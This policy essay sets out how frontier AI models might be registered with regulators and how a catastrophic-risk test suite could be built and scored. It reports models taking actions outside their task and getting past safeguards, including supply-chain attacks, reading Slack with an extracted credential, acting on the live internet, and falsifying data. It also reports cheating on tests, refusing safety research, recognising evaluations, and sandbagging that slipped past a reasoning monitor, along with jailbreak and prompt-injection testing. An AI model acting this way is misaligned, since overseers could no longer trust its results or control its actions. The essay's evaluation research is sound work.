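Duties that begin before training give officials the most time. Nuclear facilities, for example, undergo reviews from the design phase onwards. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover developers' plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on laboratories and add little safety information. In an early notice, a company can still describe how large a training run will be and how it will protect the weights, but it can't include test results.

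Registering a model at public release lets the developer provide test results for the finished model just before the risk grows, as outsiders begin to use it in ways nobody planned. But a filing at release comes too late for theft, misuse or loss of control inside the company. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others says that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, both of which a model could do before release. The report also predicts that California will have to deal with AI that fully automates AI research, which a company could use for months before it released anything.

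Most existing rules don't cover the period before a model's release. China's filing generally exempts internal use, and the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, though the EU's early notification may still alert the Commission to some models during training. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, but a developer can start using a model in January and not report on it until March.

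Companies have good reasons to object to having to test and register models before internal use. Thorough testing is slow, and the EU's Code of Practice recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. If a laboratory gave its staff a new version every week and had to test each one for that long, it would always have four versions in testing. A registry entry for an unreleased model could also reveal a company's plans to a competitor, or to a foreign intelligence service that broke into the registry.

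These objections count against requiring a full filing for every internal version, but much less against requiring a short confidential one for the few versions that matter. The duty could begin when a developer first gives a model to a large part of its staff, or lets it work with little supervision on the company's own code and computers. The entry would only need to list the checkpoint, its tools, the security around it, and the results of a few tests for cyberattacks and loss of control. Later versions would need a new entry only if their abilities or permissions had grown substantially. A developer could try to avoid the duty by calling everyday use "testing", so the rule would have to depend on what the model is allowed to do.

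The most reasonable arrangement is therefore to require a brief notice before a very large training run, the short entry before wide internal use, and the full filing before release, so that duties increase as the model gets closer to the public. Developers of small models would not have to give the notice, and developers that neither used a model widely nor released it would not have to complete the entry or the full filing.

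## What a catastrophic-risk test suite contains

A developer can't complete a full filing until someone decides which tests belong in it, and none of the laws described so far prescribes a set of tests for catastrophic risk. A *test suite* would supply a fixed set of tests, along with written procedures, scoring rules and pass rules, which determine what follows from a result. The suite would need a separate module for each way a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

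Companies have chosen their own risks to test for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and treats long-range autonomy and nuclear weapons as areas for further research. Google DeepMind tracks misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, along with automated machine-learning research. It is also exploring misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind says it based this choice on "early research" but describes no formal method.

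The two lists overlap enough to suggest four modules: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. The EU's Code of Practice also names harmful manipulation, which is harder to connect with a single catastrophic event and probably belongs elsewhere in the filing.

Each module should start from a *harm pathway*, the sequence of steps that leads from a model to mass casualties or very large damage. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends working from broad catastrophic scenarios down to the specific points where a model could help an attacker. Testers can then concentrate on the steps that stop most people today, since a model that gets a beginner past one of them may add much more danger than one that repeats the first chapter of a textbook.

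The tests vary widely in the time and effort they take. Question sets take the least. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual method as putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. In agent tasks, the model receives tools and a goal and may work for hours in a simulated setting. Trials with people, which measure how much a model helps them, can take months.

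It makes sense to run the cheap tests first. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it is unlikely to guide a novice through an experiment, and testers can stop there. A high score justifies paying for the next test, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The table outlines a suite built on this principle.

| Module | Question sets | Agent tasks | Tests with people | Result that should cause concern |
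|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting | Using specialist design software | Novices in a laboratory, with and without the model | Testers cannot rule out substantial help to a novice |
| Cyberattacks | Knowledge of software weaknesses | Hacking puzzles, attacks on simulated networks | Novices attempting the same attacks, with and without the model | The model completes a whole attack, even if only occasionally |
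| Loss of control | Honesty under pressure | Simulated jobs with opportunities to deceive, sabotage or self-replicate | Reviewers looking for sabotage in the model's work | A serious, confirmed act that nobody requested, or most of the skills for self-replication |
| Automated AI research | Research and engineering problems | Projects that take a person hours or days | Research teams, with and without the model | The model greatly speeds up work on its successors |

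### Biological and chemical weapons

Most people who might want to carry out a biological or chemical attack lack the skills to make the weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) warns that advanced models could make it easier to create known biological threats, or even new ones.

Question sets alone can no longer settle whether a model does this. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. A pass rule based on expert scores would therefore flag most leading models. It is harder to find out whether this knowledge helps a beginner do the work by hand.

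Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

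The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Only 4 of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without one (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with any effect from a three-quarters cut in a novice's chances to a 2.6-fold increase. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6 per cent rate.

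The partial results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants struggled to get good help with cloning because the models often produced wrong genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

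This design is worth copying, but it is slow. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session, and its results apply to the models of summer 2025. No developer could fit such a trial into every release. Regulators could arrange one about once a year with the best model available, then use the cheaper tests to estimate how much more capable each new model is than the one in the trial.

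The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes how several companies facing the same uncertainty in 2025 strengthened their safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial suggests that models of that period helped less than many people feared. Even so, the companies were right to add safeguards when they could not rule out the danger, because a missed danger could kill a great many people, which is far worse than inconveniencing some biologists with an unnecessary filter.

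The module must also cover specialist tools that design proteins or predict mutations. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 of them "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up). A virology quiz can't test such tools, so testers have to measure what the tools can design or predict, and whether a general model can operate them for someone who lacks the skill. In 2026, AISI began to test whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from its published description. Testers should check this too, because restricting access to a tool achieves little if anyone's coding agent can recreate it.

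### Cyberattacks

An attacker has to find a weakness in a target's software, write code that exploits it, move from the first computer to more important ones, and do damage before anyone intervenes. Defenders need many of the same skills, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to also weigh the benefit to defenders. The module should therefore measure how much of an attack a model can carry out, rather than treat knowledge of hacking as dangerous in itself.

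Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite of 95 narrow tasks, which has four tiers of difficulty and covers skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The tasks include "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI.

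To test whether a model can combine such skills, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

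These rates look quite different, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 89 per cent. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the true figure would probably be lower. But the calculation supports a pass rule that treats even one complete attack as cause for concern. Officials could use the success rate to estimate how much time and money an attacker would need.

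The two Mythos results also show why a filing must name the exact checkpoint. Anthropic gave its partners the stronger checkpoint, so a filing with only the earlier result would have reported half the success rate of the model they received.

A simulated company is much easier to attack than a well-defended power grid. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol is better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at reliably attacking hardened targets on its own. To check this claim, testers would need a simulation with up-to-date software and active defenders.

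An early-warning score is also useful. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks without reaching the company's critical level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), DeepMind responded by testing more often and bringing forward its safeguards. A regulator could adopt the same arrangement so that developers start preparing before their models are dangerous.

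### Loss of control

In this pathway, the danger comes from the model itself, even if no user wants to cause harm. A model might take an action nobody requested, hide it from its supervisors, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to machines its developer cannot reach. Testers have to measure whether a model can do these things and whether it tends to.

AISI's RepliBench measures the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or that it would try without being told to.

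A model's inclination to misbehave is harder to test because the model must have a realistic opportunity to do so. In April 2026, AISI published a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. According to AI Tech Connect, the study used 270 scenarios in which four models worked inside a simulated AI laboratory, with code adapted from eight real research projects. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, according to Nexairi, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. These refusals make the result less reassuring because a model that refuses a task produces no work for testers to inspect.

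AISI's results in September 2026 were much worse. It tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other programs depend on. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block misuse, and all the attacks were simulated.

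Another simulation suggested the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to get past a production safeguard.

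These results don't necessarily conflict. Astra may misbehave less often in ordinary work but more often when breaking the rules offers an obvious advantage. The second pattern is more worrying for catastrophic risk. A suite therefore needs a large simulation of everyday tasks and a smaller set of tests that strongly tempt the model to break the rules. The developer should have to report both results, since either one alone could mislead officials. OpenAI acknowledged in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

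### Automated AI research

This module covers AI research, which could cause harm indirectly. If models do most of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive before anyone has properly tested the last, and people may lose the ability to check the work. The Center for AI Safety reports that experts see a severe risk of losing control if models build the next generation without any human involvement.

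Testers can begin with technical tasks of known length. AISI found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent in late 2023. GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own Recursive Self-Improvement Index, but a regulator could make little use of that difference unless OpenAI also explained how many weeks or researchers a point saves.

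METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much AI models speed up AI development inside a company. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which may not capture every kind of research. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors, so outsiders can't judge how strong the conclusion is.

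A confidential filing would suit this kind of evidence much better, because officials could examine figures that a company reasonably keeps from its rivals. A doubling of the pace would be a sensible trigger for concern, because the rest of the suite would then go out of date in about half the time. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has already reached that threshold.

### Testing with and without safeguards

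Once testers know what a model can do, they need to find out whether users can make it do those things. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps control of its weights. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), thinks refusals, filters and monitoring can together make such a model very secure, but not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse.

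In the simplest safeguard test, testers send harmful requests and count the refusals. They can then repeat the requests with known jailbreaks. In the most demanding test, skilled attackers have a fixed amount of time to find a new jailbreak, ideally a universal one that works for many harmful requests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber abilities "within hours". OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release.

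A filing should include the original attack and a second test after the repair, because blocking one jailbreak doesn't necessarily stop the next. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers may get past any safeguard with enough effort, so the result should state how much time, skill and money they needed. This shows whether a safeguard might fail to an amateur in an afternoon, which is far worse than failing to a team of specialists after three months.

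Officials need results from the same model with its safeguards on and with them off. Suppose two chatbots each refuse 99 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen, but one runs on a model that provides less information than a textbook and the other on a model that could guide a novice through the work. Only a test without safeguards reveals the difference. Officials still need the test with safeguards on, because another company could offer the stronger model with no filters or monitoring, and the model would get the same capability score.

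"Without safeguards" also needs a precise definition. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers off, and AISI switched off the cyber classifiers for Astra. In both cases, the models may have kept refusals they had learned in training, as models do in China's content tests. To measure a model's full ability, testers need a version that the developer has trained to answer everything. The filing should list which safeguards were active in each test.

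For open-weight models, the most important results come from tests run without safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one protection that can remain after a model is downloaded. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. Testers should therefore fine-tune an open model on relevant data before they decide how dangerous it is.

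Testing a model without its safeguards is useful even if its weights stay secret. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, alarming capabilities found in a closed model will probably appear in models anyone can download about half a year later.

Testing a model without its safeguards can be dangerous. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. A suite must therefore specify how testers isolate the model as well as which tasks they give it. A small company without a secure laboratory should probably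 send its model to one for the most dangerous tests.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's test suite, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, covers most of these subjects. It tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It has no separate domain for automated AI research.

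The platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and reports a Risk Index for each domain. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of its first report, covers the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The table shows some of the underlying results.

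| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag puzzles | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting biological protocols | Four models outperformed human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biological requests | 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent; 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent |
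| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40 per cent of models scored above 80; 20 per cent scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30 per cent scored below 50 |

The advantage of this platform is that one organisation gives every model the same tests, so the results are comparable. The Risk Index evidently combines ability with safety, since OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low indices even though some of their models were among the most capable. The index describes the risk fairly while their safeguards hold, but it would badly understate the danger if someone stole the weights and removed the refusals. A registry should therefore record separate scores for ability and safety.

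Concordia's later reports show how quickly results can change. The main finding for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026, and in August its *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

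A severalfold rise is far larger than anything in the first report. Models had improved a great deal, but a new version of a platform can also use new tests or a new formula, either of which could raise the indices without any change in the models. To separate these causes, Concordia would need to score the same models under both versions.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' published thresholds also differ so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. For biological and cyber misuse, it proposes deriving common thresholds from expected harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model could then reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. That seems right, because nobody can repair or withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

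### How a suite ages

Even a good test may be useful for only a year or so. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can become too easy, though it doesn't measure danger. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test is too easy for its scores to distinguish the best models from each other.

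The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain much of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original 50 problems were faulty, 29 were sound, and the two or three that the best model solved would still be only 7 to 10 per cent of the sound ones.

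Tests of dangerous capabilities become outdated about as quickly. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment, about a year after models first completed any of its expert-level tasks. A top score shows only that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, so officials can't tell whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. If every leading model fails under the same rule, officials may also start to ignore it.

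Tests also lose their value when their items leak into training data. A model that has memorised the answers to a capability test will look more dangerous than it is. Leaked safeguard tests are worse, because a developer can train its model to refuse those particular requests but not similar ones, which makes the model look safer than it is. An official body should therefore write the items used for a filing and keep them secret, rather than leaving the developer to write them, as China does.

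Testers want to keep their questions secret from developers, who don't want to hand over their models' weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried with Google in 2026. After both sides approved the test code, AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were loaded into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer system. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. The questions came from a general safety suite, not a catastrophic-risk one, but the method could presumably work for catastrophic-risk tests too.

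Outsiders can't correct mistakes in test questions they never see, and the errors in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, suggest that even experts make many mistakes when writing questions. A regulator could have independent specialists check every question confidentially, and could publish retired questions unless their content is hazardous. It could also release a few practice questions so that developers know what to expect.

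Testers should number each version of the suite and report that number with every result. AISI reported a 73 per cent success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, while Digital Watch later reported 68.6 per cent on expert-level tasks in AISI's "advanced suite". The simplest explanation is that the tasks were different, but without version numbers a reader could think the model had become worse. Each version should also fix how much computing a model may use, since AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable models appear.

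When a test suite is updated, the regulator should run the old and new versions on several of the same models so that scores on the two can be compared. Suppose that three models score 60, 75 and 90 per cent on the old version, and 20, 35 and 55 per cent on the new one. A fourth model takes only the new version and scores 40 per cent. It is probably more capable than the model that scored 75 per cent on the old version, because that model scored only 35 per cent on the new one.

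A regulator should keep each version of the capability tests for about a year at most, because FrontierMath and AISI's tasks quickly became too easy. It should replace a module sooner if the best model scores above, say, 80 per cent, or if items leak. Writing and checking good items takes months, so the regulator should always have a harder version in reserve and try it on the leading models before the current one needs replacing.

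## How much a test result can show

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than it can show that the model lacks one. A model that completes a simulated attack on a company's network has shown that it can do so. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little time, the wrong tools, a badly worded prompt or bad luck.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability, and that a model might behave worse than anything testers find. It cites a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products, which their developers had presumably tested before release.

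### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that testers run a model n times and it never does the dangerous thing they are looking for. If its true chance of doing so is p in each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If p were above this bound, testers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

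| Clean runs | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 per cent | 25.9 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 0.99 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 0.30 per cent |

A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack might still have a success rate of about one in four. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without a success, which is infeasible when each run takes hours.

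The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate at 0.015 per cent. But OpenAI reports that without the explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, 11 times that bound.

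AISI found a similar effect in its supply-chain test. In one comparison, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Testers therefore learn more from a few hundred runs with each of several wordings than from thousands with one.

### Setting a pass rule

An earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later one did so in 6 of 10. The exact 95 per cent interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result, is 6.7 to 65.2 per cent for the earlier checkpoint and 26.2 to 87.8 per cent for the later one. If both were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of small samples). The later checkpoint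 may well be better, but 20 attempts are too few to establish that.

A pass rule based on a single cut-off score does not account for this uncertainty. Suppose a model passes if it completes fewer than five attacks out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would pass 38 per cent of the time, while one with a rate of 40 per cent would fail 37 per cent of the time. If a developer could run the test three times and file only the best result, the model with the 50 per cent rate would have a 76 per cent chance of passing. The rule should fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to file the results of all of them.

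More attempts make the intervals much narrower. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is 21 to 40 per cent, and with 60 successes it is 50 to 70 per cent, so the two no longer overlap.

A better rule would require the upper bound, not the score, to be below the line. If the line were 20 per cent, ten clean attempts would not be enough, because they give an upper bound of 26 per cent, but 14 would. This would give developers a reason to test more, since a very small test could never produce a pass.

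A rule that treats even one complete attack as cause for concern also needs a minimum number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Testers would need 59 attempts to reduce that chance below 5 per cent.

Question sets have the same problem, because the questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. Astra scored above the threshold on three. On the fourth, which has 108 questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 45 per cent against a threshold of 54 per cent, with every refusal counted as a correct answer. The 95 per cent interval is about 36 to 55 per cent, so even this result doesn't clearly put Astra below the threshold, which is based on only 19 scientists. OpenAI treated the model as dangerous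 enough to need strong safeguards, which was sensible given three results above the threshold and a doubtful fourth.

### Small rates and many attempts

The earlier calculation for repeated network attacks follows a general formula. If a model does something dangerous with probability p in each attempt, the chance of at least one such act in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Apollo's rate of 0.17 per cent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is about 16 per cent over 100 runs and 82 per cent over 1,000. A model that shows no dangerous act in 1,000 test runs could still have a rate of 0.3 per cent, which would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one dangerous act in the next 1,000 uses. A popular model might be used that many times within minutes.

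The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It gives too low a figure for an attacker who learns from each failure, and too high a figure for one who keeps sending a request that the filter always blocks. Suppose that one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent, so the formula gives a 14 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed. But if an attacker picks one attack at random and repeats it 15 times, the chance is still 1 per cent, because the other 99 attacks fail every time.

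It is better to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried to redirect Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A filing should give success rates for several numbers of attempts, including as many as a determined attacker could make.

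### Weak elicitation

If a test fails to draw out a model's ability, no calculation can correct the result. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with a threshold for concern of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give about 86 per cent here. Whether Astra exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how testers count refusals, so a pass rule must specify the method. For a capability test, the rule should use one of the two methods that give the higher scores.

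Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse removes much of this guesswork, but that version isn't always the stronger one. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. Developers should test both and report the better result, as OpenAI did.

A test's time limit also affects its result. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, it first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

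A test suite should set minimum requirements for time, computing power, tools and prompts. Casper and Mindermann want reports to record the system's version and environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. Independent testers could also spend a week trying to beat the developer's score. If they beat it easily, the developer probably didn't try hard enough.

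### Leaked test items and clues

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra's training data might have described the flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI also built a version of the test that contained only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Its ability was evidently real, although the perfect score measured it poorly. Test items newer than a model's knowledge cutoff are the best remedy, and a regulator could require some in every test.

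A test can also accidentally give clues to its answers. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't reveal that exactly one always would, but some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable whose name contained "single_true". With that clue, a model could score 20 per cent by guessing, and the threshold for concern was 30 per cent. OpenAI found the clue by analysing transcripts, which testers should do routinely.

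### Cheating

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

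The result depends almost entirely on how testers count these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

If the limit for passing were 40 hours, Sol would pass under the first treatment and fail under the other two. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The last counts software skills that Sol didn't demonstrate, although breaking into the test environment is itself a worrying skill. METR relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research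 were not far beyond those of other leading models.

Cheating is a particular problem on the hardest tasks, where it may be the only way a model can succeed. OpenAI chose very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3 per cent of runs.

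Testers should report all three treatments, fix the weakness the model exploited, and run the task again. They can also prevent some cheating. The current version of ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI took those problems from, keeps the model offline and uses a second model to check that each attack exploited the intended flaw.

A low cheating rate isn't necessarily good news. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR will worry that they have learned to avoid detection.

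### Evaluation awareness

In one experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Newer measurements are higher, though the tests differ. Apollo found that, at one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent.

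These figures are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked up to five questions about which was which. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can produce near-random answers from another.

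Li and colleagues score each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on awareness of being tested, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly. The real conversations also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

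A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would because it is being watched, or worse because it believes that nothing is real. Astra often considered whether AISI's supply-chain test was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of real danger. But in real incidents, models from other companies have acted out of scope after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated, so a model that attacks only what it believes is fake could still do real harm.

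A model could also deliberately score badly to hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. If the safety threshold were 80 per cent, that drop would turn a failure into a pass. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform on its own initiative.

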